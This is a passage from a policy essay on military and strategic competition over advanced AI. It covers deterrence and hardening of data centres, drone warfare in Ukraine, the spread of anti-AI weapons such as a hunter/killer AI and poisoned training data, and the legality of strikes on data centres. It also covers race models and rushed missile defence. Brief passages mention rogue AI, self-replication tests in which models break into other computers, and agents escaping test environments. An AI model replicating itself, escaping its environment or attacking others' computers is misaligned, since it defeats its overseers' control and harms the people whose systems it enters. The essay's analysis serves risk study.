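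Fearon's point about cyberattacks applies better here. If both sides may have broken into each other's military systems, neither can be confident that a complicated operation will work, which makes starting one riskier. He says this may be "a mild force for peace" if the two sides are roughly equal. A state that could clean its own systems and still disable its rival's would have more reason to attack.

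### Does hardening provoke an attack or prevent one?

Hardening means making a facility, chip or model harder to attack, for example by shielding, burying or dispersing it. Hendrycks and colleagues oppose hardening data centres because they think it can provoke an early strike. They base this argument on the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited the United States and the Soviet Union to two missile defence sites each, one around the capital and one around a field of missile silos. A later protocol cut this to one site each, and the United States withdrew in 2002. The reasoning was that a country with good defences might strike first and hope to stop the few missiles its enemy had left. The enemy would foresee this and build more missiles or attack before the defences were ready. By the same logic, a government that watches a rival dig a bunker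 for its AI project may sabotage the project while it still can.

Michael Mazarr of RAND argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM inverts the logic of mutual assured destruction, which kept the peace in the Cold War by making a first strike futile. He proposes that the United States and China promise not to strike each other's AI projects, and that each hide, disperse, defend and harden its own in case the promise fails.

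Both readings fit the history. The superpowers limited the defence of their cities, but they also put missiles in concrete silos and hid them in submarines, which made a first strike look hopeless. A hardened data centre could act like a silo, ensuring only that its owner can't be quickly knocked out of the race, but unfortunately the same building could also act like a missile shield, letting its owner work undisturbed on a way to disarm everyone else.

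*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) makes the fullest case for resilience. Riding out an attack means surviving it and carrying on. Frelinger and Mueller worry less about who reaches AGI first than about governments believing that the first will win everything, because that belief gives them a reason to race and perhaps to attack. They mainly propose that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter the AI-enabled weapons that rivals might build, rather than try to win the race or slow it down.

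The earlier MAIM calculation helps show where the two camps differ. An attack is worthwhile if *p* × *q* × *L* is greater than *R*, where *p* is the chance of disaster, *q* is the chance that the attack prevents it, *L* is the loss from the disaster and *R* is the loss from attacking. The first row repeats the earlier starting example.

| Situation | *p* | *q* | *L* | *p* × *q* × *L* | *R* | Attack pays? |
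|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival's project is exposed | 0.2 | 0.5 | 100 | 10 | 5 | Yes |
| Rival has finished hardening it | 0.2 | 0.1 | 100 | 2 | 5 | No |
| Project is exposed, but the government has countermeasures to the rival's AI weapons | 0.2 | 0.5 | 20 | 2 | 5 | No |

Once hardening is finished, it removes the reason to attack, as Frelinger and Mueller hope. But a government that might have waited for better intelligence can see that it will lose its chance if it waits, so it may attack during construction, as Hendrycks and colleagues fear. Countermeasures don't have this drawback in this example. They make the government that owns them less afraid of losing the race, and so less inclined to attack.

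Hendrycks and colleagues are right only if the rival is already so worried that attacking the project while it is exposed seems worthwhile. The rival must also believe that sabotage would work now but not later, and must see the construction early enough to act. Seeing it in time should be easy, because underground sites take a long time to build. Mutual sabotage is the dominant outcome in Root's game-theory model of the race, which gives some support to the idea that states would attack while they could. If the model were extended to include dangers to both countries, such as misuse or misaligned AI, it could produce conditions for cooperation instead.

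Frelinger and Mueller's argument depends instead on the leader's advantage growing slowly enough for others to adapt. Otherwise, surviving an attack would be of little use. Mazarr expects slow growth because he thinks superintelligence will arrive in many small steps, and in some fields long before others. Fearon adds that AGI probably won't end nuclear deterrence, so a nuclear power that lost the race could still protect itself. But if recursive self-improvement produced superintelligence within weeks, a country might survive every attack and still end up at its rival's mercy.

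The rival must also recognise resilience as defensive. *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an unsigned blog review of the Rideout paper, objects that Beijing could see hardening as preparation for a breakout. It also doubts the paper's claim that the strategy would be relatively cheap, since money and engineers devoted to protection are unavailable for research. By contrast, Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that resilience should be a core part of a competitive AI strategy.

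The reviewer says Frelinger and Mueller contradict themselves by criticising MAIM for assuming that states can tell when a rival is close to AGI, while proposing a new intelligence centre to spot dangerous military uses of AI. The two positions may be compatible, because a new weapon usually has to leave the laboratory for testing, which makes it easier to detect than a training run that can stay inside.

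Timing probably matters more than either camp allows. If a country adds ordinary protections gradually, while nobody seems close to superintelligence, a rival has little reason for a desperate attack. Moving the leading project into a mountain just as it begins to automate its own research would be much more alarming. Mueller also mentions in his Perry World House essay that China may not want to attack at all. It might prefer to let the Americans reach AGI first, then copy their work and put it to better use. In that case, stopping spies would matter more than hardening against missiles.

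### Jamming and drones in Ukraine

The drone war in Ukraine is a much better documented case of measure and countermeasure. By 2023 both armies were using large numbers of first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot flies through a video link. A basic one costs around $500. The obvious defence was to jam the radio signal. In May 2023 Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence research organisation, estimated that Russia had at least one major electronic warfare system for every 10 km of front, and that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones of all kinds a month.

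Jamming also affected weapons that steer by satellite. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, an American research organisation, told Congress in 2024 that the success rate of the Excalibur guided shell had fallen from 70 per cent to 6 per cent as Russian jammers adapted.

Drone makers first switched to other radio frequencies, which worked until the jammers covered those too. In 2024 Russia began using fibre-guided drones, which jammers can't stop, and Ukraine soon followed. But the fibre limits the drone's range and can snag on trees, and the reel is heavy.

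Onboard AI offered another way round jamming. The pilot picks a target on the screen, and software in the drone follows it through the camera. If the signal fails in the last few hundred metres, where jamming is often strongest, the drone keeps going. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies reported in March 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent.

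With a 15 per cent success rate, a hit takes about seven drones and costs $3,300. At 75 per cent, it costs about $670, so the software lowers the cost of a hit even if it doubles the price of the drone. The 75 per cent rate is probably too high for the front as a whole, since it describes drones with working guidance and the software can lose a target behind smoke or trees. In February 2025 Watling and Reynolds found that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukrainian FPV drones still failed to reach their targets. Drones nevertheless accounted for 60 to 70 per cent of the Russian equipment that Ukraine damaged or destroyed.

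Defenders who could no longer rely on jamming went back to physical protection. They hung nets over supply roads, welded cages to vehicles and gave soldiers shotguns. Some armies are also testing microwave weapons.

Ukraine also built drones to hunt other drones. At first its pilots mainly used them to ram Russian reconnaissance aircraft, and in 2025 they also began using fast interceptors against Shaheds. One well-known model, the Sting, costs roughly $2,500. Even if only half of them hit (an illustrative figure), Ukraine would spend $5,000 to bring down a drone worth perhaps $35,000. The cost ratio, which heavily favoured the attacker when Ukraine used Patriot missiles, would then be about 7 to 1 in the defender's favour. In July 2025 President Zelenskyy set a target of 1,000 interceptors a day. Russia started using a jet-powered version of the Shahed that is much harder to catch.

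### From drones to frontier models

The war in Ukraine is fairly good evidence that a successful defence makes opponents look for a method it doesn't affect. Jamming made fibre and onboard AI worth paying for, and the high price of missiles made interceptors worth paying for. The older measures are still useful, since a jammer still stops an ordinary radio drone. Neither attackers nor defenders won for good, so the war can be used to show that offence always beats defence in AI, or the reverse, only by ignoring what happened later.

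The comparison with drone warfare is weaker for competition over frontier models. A drone crew knows within minutes whether a new method worked, and the enemy can often copy it from the wreckage. A government that hardens a data centre may never learn whether the protection worked, and its rival can't inspect a training run as it could a crashed drone. Drones are also cheap enough to lose by the thousand, whereas a leading developer could depend on only a few dozen sites.

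Russia and Ukraine were already at war, so a better jammer could not start one, but a new bunker or bomb might start a war between two nuclear powers at peace. Each side in Ukraine also caught up with the other's advances within months, whereas MAIM's supporters fear that catching up would be impossible after an intelligence recursion.

Software that guides an FPV drone through jamming to a moving vehicle would more easily guide one to a data centre of a million square feet, so jammers protect a data centre mainly against older drones without such software.

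## How these weapons spread and whom else they harm

A government that builds a weapon against AI has to expect other governments, and perhaps criminals, to get it too. How soon they do depends mostly on whether they need rare materials, a workshop or just a copy of a file.

### Bombs, drones and files

Nuclear pulse weapons spread very slowly. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, more than 80 years after the first test. A newcomer needs a missile, a warhead, and plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which take large and conspicuous plants to produce. A country with a small arsenal might manage one burst, but not the 50 to 100 needed to cover the contiguous United States.

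Attack drones spread much faster. Russia bought Shahed drones from Iran in 2022 and was building its own version the next year. In July 2025 the Pentagon displayed a cheap drone modelled on the Shahed. Somebody still has to make each drone, so 1,000 of them at $35,000 apiece cost $35 million.

Nearly all the cost of software is in producing the first copy. If a government spent, say, $100 million developing a hunter/killer AI, a thief could copy it for little more than the price of a disk. The original would remain in place, so the owner might not know about the theft.

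| Weapon | What a new owner needs | Cost of one more | Ease of copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear pulse | Fissile material, a warhead, a missile | Very high | Very hard, even with the design |
| High-power microwave weapon | Specialised electronics, a large power supply, a trained crew | High | Hard |
| Attack drone | A workshop, commercial parts, explosives | About $500 to $50,000 | Fairly easy, even from wreckage |
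| Poisoned training data | Somewhere to publish text that developers will collect | Almost nothing | Very easy |
| Hunter/killer AI | The weights, and chips to run them | Almost nothing | Very easy once it exists |

The last row is a guess about something nobody has built. Perhaps only a few developers could build the first hunter, but that would do little to slow the spread of the second.

### EternalBlue

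The US National Security Agency (NSA) has already lost control of a stockpiled cyberweapon called EternalBlue, which broke into Windows computers through a flaw in how they shared files over a network. The agency reportedly used it for more than five years without telling Microsoft about the flaw. The NSA then reportedly learned that EternalBlue had been stolen and warned Microsoft, which released a fix on 14 March 2017. On 14 April, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue for anyone to use.

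The WannaCry worm used it four weeks later, on 12 May, to lock the files on more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and demand a ransom. English hospitals and clinics cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments, and the British government later put the cost to the health service at £92 million. Estimates of the worldwide damage range from hundreds of millions of dollars to $4 billion. Britain and the United States blamed North Korea.

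Marcus Hutchins, a British researcher, stopped most of WannaCry's spread within hours, partly by luck. He noticed that the worm tried to contact an unregistered web address, and he registered it to track infections. The worm turned out to shut itself down if the address answered. A rogue AI studying a captured hunter might find the hunter's off switch in much the same way.

NotPetya followed on 27 June. It entered Ukrainian companies through an update to a popular accounting program, then spread using EternalBlue and passwords it took from infected machines. The passwords let it into computers that already had Microsoft's fix. It looked like ransomware, but its victims could not get their files back by paying. The White House put the damage at more than $10 billion, and the shipping company Maersk expected to lose up to $300 million. Western governments blamed the Russian military, although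 NotPetya also hit Russian companies, including the state oil firm Rosneft.

### What a stolen hunter could do

A hunter AI kept for emergencies would be a similar kind of secret, and worth more to a thief. AI companies may be less secure than the NSA, which is one of the best-protected organisations in the world. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026) summarises a July 2025 discussion among about 50 specialists. Participants said that many leading AI developers still had security closer to that of a university or a start-up. They also worried about groups that could adapt a stolen model but could never train one like it.

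After EternalBlue was stolen, the NSA could tell Microsoft about the one flaw it depended on, and Microsoft could fix that flaw for everybody. A hunter would have to find new flaws as it went, so no single fix would protect people from a stolen copy. The original owner could list the flaws the hunter had used in tests, but not the ones it would find later.

In other ways a hunter would be easier to contain. EternalBlue was small enough to post on a website and ran on ordinary computers, while a capable hunter might need several data-centre chips. Many petty criminals would be unable to run one, though governments could. The NSA also used EternalBlue repeatedly, and each use gave someone a chance to notice it. A government could keep a hunter on a disconnected computer until it was needed. But engineers would have to keep updating it to deal with newer AI, and every update would give an insider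 or a spy another chance to steal it.

A hunter could also cause harm without being stolen if its operators lost control of it. Participants in the 2025 discussion cited the Morris worm of 1988 as a very simple precedent. Its author lost control of it soon after releasing it.

### A weapon against AI is a weapon against computers

A rogue AI would run on the same kinds of computer as other software. To remove it, a hunter program would have to break into a computer, search it, delete files and resist whoever controlled the machine. Someone who changed the description of what to delete could use the program against a competitor's AI model or a bank's accounts.

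Most of the other weapons have the same problem. A microwave beam that stops a drone's flight computer can also stop a delivery drone. The exceptions are attacks that exploit how models learn or recognise images. A poisoned document doesn't affect a computer that isn't training a model on it, and a sticker that hides a tank from image-recognition software won't hide it from a soldier.

The best general-purpose models already have some of the skills a hunter needs. In self-replication tests by Air and colleagues, models had to break into other computers, as a hunter or a criminal would, but the targets were deliberately weak.

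Developers try to keep attackers from using these skills. OpenAI, for example, normally runs filters that block such attacks. But filters protect people only while the developer is running the model. Someone who stole the weights could run the model without the filters, and a model that anyone can download may never have had filters.

The self-replication tests also suggest that keeping one company's best model from attackers probably delays them by months rather than years. Qwen3.6-27B, which is free to download, succeeded about twice as often as Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model from November 2025, although Qwen's task was easier because it was copying a much smaller model.

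Restrictions can also drive customers away. *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn't Ready* (Balents, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Washington ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access to its most capable models, which briefly went offline worldwide. Some customers reportedly moved to Chinese open-source models, which the American government had even less power to restrict.

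### Would defenders gain more?

There is a good case that these tools help defenders more than attackers. A software company can search its own code before release, with full access and as much computing power as it can afford, and one fix can protect all its customers. Participants in the 2025 discussion expected AI to help defenders close flaws faster than attackers could exploit them. They thought criminals would then put more effort into deceiving people with better phishing messages and faked voices.

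EternalBlue shows the weakness in this argument. Microsoft's fix had been available for 59 days when WannaCry struck, and for 105 days when NotPetya did. The flaw had already been found, but the victims had not installed the fix or, with NotPetya, were connected to someone who hadn't. The participants said that heavy workloads, regulations and the cost of fitting new tools into old systems slow defenders down more than the technology does. They were speaking before the models of 2026 came out.

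Large cloud companies are likely to benefit most from defensive AI because they can update their own machines quickly. A hospital with old equipment and a small technical staff will benefit least, and could be worse off if attackers get the same tools first.

### What export controls and treaties cover

Nuclear weapons have the strictest rules. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 forbids its nuclear members to give these weapons to anyone and forbids its other members to acquire them. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea left. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere and in space, which would rule out testing a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse. China never signed that treaty, and the United States maintains that it does not cover the use of nuclear weapons in war.

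The main agreement on drones is the Missile Technology Control Regime, whose 35 members promise to control exports of missiles and drones that can fly at least 300 km. Iran's Shahed drone can fly that far, but Iran is not a member. The range limit leaves out the small drones that armies use at the front, and export rules cannot easily stop people from buying the motors and cameras that hobbyists use.

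The Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary agreement among 42 states, covers microwave weapons and some cyberweapons. Its list of military goods includes high-power radio systems that can destroy a target or make it abandon its mission. In 2013 the members agreed to control the systems used to create and direct intrusion software, though not the intrusion software itself. In 2019 they added software specially designed for military cyberattacks, which would probably cover a hunter AI built for an army. China is not a member. The controls also generally do not apply to software in the public domain, so they would stop applying to a hunter AI once somebody had leaked it.

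A general-purpose model that is very good at breaking into computers fits these lists badly, because nobody designed it specially for attack. A US rule issued in January 2025 would have controlled exports of some advanced models' weights, except for models that anyone could download. In May 2025, the government announced that it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it.

None of these agreements covers poisoned training data or misleading stickers. Many countries have computer crime laws that could apply to a person who poisoned a company's data, but these laws are of little use against a foreign intelligence service.

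### When a data centre is a lawful target

While export controls limit who has a weapon, the law of armed conflict limits how any side may use it in a war, whoever started the war. A state that bombed a rival's AI project in peacetime would also have to show that the UN Charter allowed it to use force at all.

Under the law of armed conflict, a building is either a military objective or a civilian object. *Dual-Use Objects and Dual-Purpose Attacks* (2026), from the US Military Academy's Lieber Institute, notes that the law does not recognise "dual-use" as a category. A data centre becomes a military objective only if it passes both parts of an almost universally accepted test from a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. It must make an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, use or purpose, and destroying, capturing or disabling it must offer a definite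 military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

The first part is fairly easy to meet if an army is using the building. According to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, storing military intelligence or running military AI would be enough, but a contract with the army would not be enough by itself, nor would having once trained a model the army now uses. The army must be using the data centre at the time of the attack, or be going to use it later.

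"Purpose" means future use, and it matters most for frontier AI because almost any large cluster of chips could do military work one day. Just Security's *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target* requires evidence reliable enough for a reasonable commander to conclude that the enemy will use the building, and rules out worst-case guesses. Lieber Institute's *Dual-Purpose Objects* (2026) goes further, arguing that a contract for military use can be enough to show what the enemy intends, and that even privately owned servers might qualify if they have suitable capabilities. On that reading, an enemy could make a case for bombing many of the world's largest AI data centres in a war. The stricter reading seems safer, since most of a modern economy could be useful to an army.

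Lawyers also disagree about backups. Suppose an army runs the same model in three data centres and can switch between them in minutes. The Lieber Institute suggests that destroying one might not give the attacker the military advantage the law requires. Just Security's analysis of the Amazon strikes argues that there would still be an advantage, but a small one, which could justify less harm to civilians. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, holds that the attacker's advantage must be assessed without regard to backups. If UNIDIR is right, keeping copies of a model in several data centres gives those buildings no extra legal protection.

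### A bank, a hospital and an army in one building

Suppose a data centre has 10,000 servers. A bank uses 8,000, a hospital uses 1,500 and an army uses the other 500 to run AI that selects targets. That AI contributes to military action, so if destroying the servers would slow the army down, the majority view is that the whole building is a military objective, even though 95 per cent of its servers are civilian. A minority view is that if the attacker can identify and hit only the army's part, the rest keeps its civilian status.

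The attacker must next consider proportionality, the rule that an attack is unlawful if the expected harm to civilians and civilian objects would be "excessive" compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The United States and Israel would not count damage to the 9,500 civilian servers, because they are part of a building that has become a military objective. The International Committee of the Red Cross would count damage to every server that the attacker could identify as purely civilian. On either view, the attacker has to count harm to staff, neighbours and nearby buildings.

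The attacker must also count foreseeable deaths and injuries from the loss of service. If the hospital can no longer see which drugs its patients are taking, some of them may die. If bank customers can't pay for lunch, that inconvenience doesn't count unless it leads to something worse, such as serious hunger. But an attacker may not know that the hospital relies on the data centre, because data centres rarely reveal whose work they are doing. In that case, the harm to patients might not be foreseeable enough to count.

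The last step is to take all feasible precautions. If a cyberattack could cut off the army's 500 servers without hurting anyone, the attacker should use it instead of a bomb. If the attacker has to bomb the building, it might do it at night, when fewer people are working. Some of those people may have lost their protection from attack. UNIDIR points out that civilians who take a direct part in hostilities can be attacked, and nobody has settled whether running a dual-use data centre counts as taking a direct part.

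The army must also do what is feasible to protect civilians from the effects of attacks, for example by using its own data centre or by avoiding buildings that serve hospitals. South Korea has a separate defence data centre, so a North Korean attack on it in 2017 did not affect civilian services. Sharing data centres with civilians is cheaper and gives an army access to better chips. But mixing military and civilian work may itself raise legal concerns if it makes a strike more likely or more harmful, Castellanos-Jankiewicz of the Asser Institute, a Dutch centre for international law, told The Intercept (2026). *Data Centers at War* (Klonowska and Schmitt, 2026) points out that much of the risk is fixed before any war begins, when governments and companies decide where to build.

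### How lawyers judged the 2026 strikes

Most lawyers who judged Iran's strikes on Amazon thought them unlawful. *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026), published on the international law blog Opinio Juris, called them likely war crimes. Vincent Boulanin of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute told Euronews that the site he was discussing was very likely purely civilian. Just Security was more cautious and found that public information did not allow a definite judgment, because it was unclear whether any army had used the buildings.

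The little that is known does not support Iran's case for attacking the data centres. The United States generally requires its cloud contractors to keep government data in the United States or on American bases. Iranian state television said the attacks were meant to "identify the role" of the data centres in supporting the enemy. But an attacker must establish that role before attacking, and must treat a building as civilian if its status is in doubt.

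If Russia's claim that Ukrainian data centres processed military intelligence is true, it would satisfy the first part of the test, but Russia would have to show this for each building. The attacks also had a large effect on civilians. The Kyiv Independent's *Why Russia's war on Ukraine's data centers could backfire on Moscow* reports that about 100,000 households in Kyiv lost internet access after the strike of 23 September. Tetiana Trach of the Institute for the Study of War told the newspaper that the strikes were part of a wider campaign to damage Ukraine's economy and make civilian life harder. Neither aim is a military advantage in the legal sense.

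Ukraine's strikes on Yandex raise similar doubts. Joseph Jarnecki of the Royal United Services Institute said they likely violated the law, as Fakti.bg's *Data Center Strikes* reported. Kubo Mačák, a specialist in the law of armed conflict, would accept a data centre as a target if it stored military intelligence or ran military AI. Hosting bots or propaganda accounts would not be enough, according to UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex data centers caused disruptions in Russia*. So even if the strikes reduced bot activity, as President Zelenskyy suggested, that would not justify them legally.

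The data centre at Sasovo is a harder case. It stands in the grounds of a machine-tool plant that supplies Russia's defence industry and has been under British sanctions since 2024. In *Russia's largest Yandex data center reportedly hit in drone attack*, the Kyiv Independent could not establish whether the drones were aimed at the plant, the data centre or both. If Ukraine was attacking the plant, it may have had a lawful target, and the damage to the data centre would count as civilian harm when judging whether the attack was proportionate. If it was attacking the data centre, it needed evidence that the data centre itself was a lawful target.

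The October strikes caused outages that affected glucose monitors as well as taxi apps and digital wallets, according to Digital Economic Security Lab's *Data centre warfare* (2026). The monitor outages matter far more legally, because a diabetic patient who loses readings may be physically harmed. The lab also found that organisations in Central Asia, Belarus and Moldova appeared to use Yandex's email and domain name services, so the harm may have spread to countries that were not fighting.

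A senior official familiar with the Yandex operation said the Ukrainians wanted to show Russia that they could carry out such attacks too, according to Fakti.bg. That may be good deterrence, but both countries have accepted the 1977 rules, which forbid reprisals against civilian objects. If the Yandex data centres were civilian, Russia's earlier attacks did not make it lawful to strike them.

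## Competition and the deployment of untested systems

A government that fears falling behind has a reason to use an AI system, or a defence against one, before testing it properly. Testing takes months, and a rival may get ahead in that time. AI developers face a similar choice when deciding how long to examine a new model before releasing it. Researchers have built several mathematical models of such races. Two American missile defence programmes show what can go wrong when armed forces rely on a system too early or too much.

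### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first truly powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. Precautions therefore slow a team down, and a less capable team can beat a more capable one by taking fewer of them.

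The outcome then depends only on the winner's precautions. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it and 1 − *e* to each of the other teams, where *e* is the enmity between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If *e* = 0, teams don't mind who wins, and if *e* = 1, they think a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

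The maximum capability, μ, determines how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. A team that drops every precaution raises its score by 1, which is ten times the full range of capabilities if μ is 0.1 but only a fifth of it if μ is 5.

Armstrong and colleagues calculate the Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing its safety level while the others keep theirs. They do this for teams that know nobody's capability (not even their own), for teams that know only their own, and for teams that know everyone's.

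### Two teams that know each other's strength

With full information the more capable team always wins, but it can't be as careful as it would like. Suppose it is ahead by *D* and chooses safety *s*. To overtake it, the rival would have to cut its own safety to just under *s* − *D*, and could then expect a payoff of about *s* − *D*. If the rival lets the leader win, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*). It will hold back as long as:

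*s* − *D* ≤ *s*(1 − *e*)

This is the same as *s* ≤ *D*/*e*. The leader therefore chooses a safety level of *D*/*e*, or 1 if *D*/*e* is more than 1.

| Lead *D* | Enmity *e* | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |

In the second row, the rival would have to cut its safety to 0.3 to overtake the leader, for an expected payoff of 0.3. Holding back gives it the same expected payoff (0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3), so it gains nothing by racing. If the leader raised its safety to 0.6, the rival could overtake with a safety level of 0.4 and expect 0.4, which is more than the 0.36 it would get by holding back.

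Both teams lose from this. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) gives a formula for what each team can expect on average, before anyone knows who will lead. If the average safety level is *S*, each team expects:

*S*/*n* + (1 − *e*) × *S* × (*n* − 1)/*n*

For two teams with *e* = 1 and μ = 1, the average safety level is one third, so each team has an expected payoff of one sixth. If both had taken every precaution, the same team would still have won, and each team's expected payoff would have been one half. A windfall clause, which is a promise by AI companies to share any extraordinarily large profits, might help in this model by lowering *e*, since it would make defeat less painful.

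### The number of teams, their enmity and what they know

The table gives the chance of disaster when μ = 1, calculated from the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice*.

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

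The first of the three information columns is the easiest to derive. If a team cuts its safety *s* by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, where *e* is enmity. But with probability 1/*n* the team would have won anyway, and in that case the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = μ/(*en*), so safety falls as the number of teams or the enmity between them rises.

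Greater enmity between teams raises the danger or leaves it unchanged, whatever the teams know about capabilities. Adding teams usually raises the danger too. The one exception is that more teams can make the race safer when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. With the importance of capability set at μ = 5 and enmity at *e* = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3 per cent with two teams and 1.3 per cent with five. Only a weak team takes big risks in this case, and the winner of a five-way race is rarely weak.

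A surprising result is that the race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about their positions. A team that doesn't know where it stands takes moderate precautions because it may be ahead, while a team that knows it is weak has little to lose by taking risks. When every team's position is known to all, the leader takes risks whenever the runner-up is close behind.

This is awkward for MAIM, which depends on states watching one another's projects closely. If the model is right, inspections that revealed a very close race could make both sides less careful. But Armstrong and colleagues did not consider sabotage, and the teams in their model cannot use what they know to reach an agreement.

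### What the model leaves out

Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge several simplifications in their model. Teams either know a capability exactly or not at all, every team dislikes every other equally, and there is no uncertainty about how safe a given set of precautions is. The teams go straight to the equilibrium, whereas real developers would adjust to one another over months or years. The model has no pauses, no governments, and no partial disasters that might frighten everyone into being more careful.

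This model also treats precautions as always slowing developers down, which is too simple because precautions can save time too. A developer whose agents keep breaking out of their test environment will lose time dealing with the consequences. *Against racing to AGI* describes an argument against slowing down, which is that safety researchers need to study the most capable models and may also need to use them in their work. If so, slowing the development of these models would slow safety research too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present this as one of the better arguments for racing, although they reject racing overall.

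Later models deal with some of these gaps. In *To regulate or not* (2019), developers need many rounds to reach the goal. Those that skip precautions move faster and save money, but they bear the risk themselves. This assumption is reasonable when an unsafe product mainly ruins the company that made it, but it is a poor fit for a rogue AI, which would harm everyone.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to full speed, while safety research gradually raises the level of capability that is safe. The firms can sustain a policy of pausing when they get slightly too far above the safe level (pacing), but they race if they are far above it. At intermediate levels of danger, both pacing and racing are stable, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. Faster safety research favours pacing,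 but a race would still be possible even if safety research advanced almost as fast as AI can.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports that hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain in a longer race, nearly the opposite of what Armstrong and colleagues found for a single sprint. The findings probably differ because a developer in a sprint can use information about a rival only to decide how much risk to take, while in a longer race it can also check whether the rival is keeping to the slower pace. Governments and AI companies deal with each other repeatedly, so the longer race seems closer to their situation, at least until one of them thinks the race is about to end.

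The payoffs in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) show how two stable outcomes can arise. Two developers that are always safe get 59 points each. If only one is unsafe, the safe one gets 5.4 points and the unsafe one gets 121.6, unless a disaster wipes out its winnings. Two unsafe developers get 68 each, again unless there is a disaster.

| Risk of disaster for an unsafe developer | Best reply to a safe rival | Best reply to an unsafe rival |
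|---|---|---|
| Below 51.5% | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| 51.5% to 92.1% | Safe | Unsafe |
| Above 92.1% | Safe | Safe |

At a 60 per cent risk, for example, being unsafe against a safe rival is worth 48.6 points on average, compared with 59 for staying safe. Against an unsafe rival, being unsafe is worth 27.2, compared with only 5.4 for staying safe, so neither developer wants to be the only careful one. The experiment's main finding is that falling behind leads to unsafe development, whereas in the two-team case above the leader skimps on safety, and real races may have both problems.

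### The missile interceptors of 2004

In December 2002 President George W. Bush announced that he had directed the Pentagon to field a defence against long-range missiles, starting in 2004. Its interceptors are based in Alaska and California. Each releases a "kill vehicle" that must steer itself into a warhead above the atmosphere, at a combined speed of about 10 km per second. In *Technical Realities* (2004), the Union of Concerned Scientists objected that the system would have "no demonstrated defensive capability" and asked Congress to require realistic tests before deployment. The group was campaigning against the plan, but government auditors later confirmed some of its concerns.

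The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in 2004 that attempts to intercept a target had been delayed by more than ten months. The deployment date stayed the same despite these delays.

GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2006) describes how the deadline changed the programme. The Missile Defense Agency had planned eight steps, including a test of the whole system with hardware like the final version's, before it decided to produce anything. To save time, it instead developed the technology, finished the design, tested it and built the interceptors at the same time.

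The agency fielded equipment sooner than it had first planned, but by the end of 2005 it had ten fewer interceptors and two fewer radars than its 2003 goals called for. It expected the first stage of the wider missile defence system to cost about $7.7 billion instead of $6.7 billion, even though it had put off some of the work. Nobody knew how well the interceptors would perform, because the agency had never successfully tested the whole system from start to finish. Its own audits found unclear design requirements and poorly controlled changes to the interceptor.

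GAO recommended going back to proving each stage before starting the next. The Pentagon did not agree to any of the recommended actions. According to SpaceNews, a later GAO report blamed the 2004 deadline for the early delivery of upgraded interceptors that then needed an extensive retrofit.

There is a reasonable case for what the Pentagon did. Tests had shown that the separate stages, such as detecting a launch and tracking a missile, could work, and a country facing a few North Korean missiles might prefer a doubtful interceptor to none. An interceptor that misses does little harm beyond its cost, unless leaders take bigger risks because they think they are protected. A hunter/killer AI released on the same reasoning could do far more damage if it failed, because it would be breaking into other people's computers.

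### Patriot and friendly aircraft

During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down an American fighter and a British fighter, killing three crew members. Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* reports that a Patriot system mistakenly tracked another American fighter, which bombed a radar in response.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war and judged the missile defence a substantial success. Patriot batteries fired at all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas they were protecting, hit eight and probably hit the ninth.

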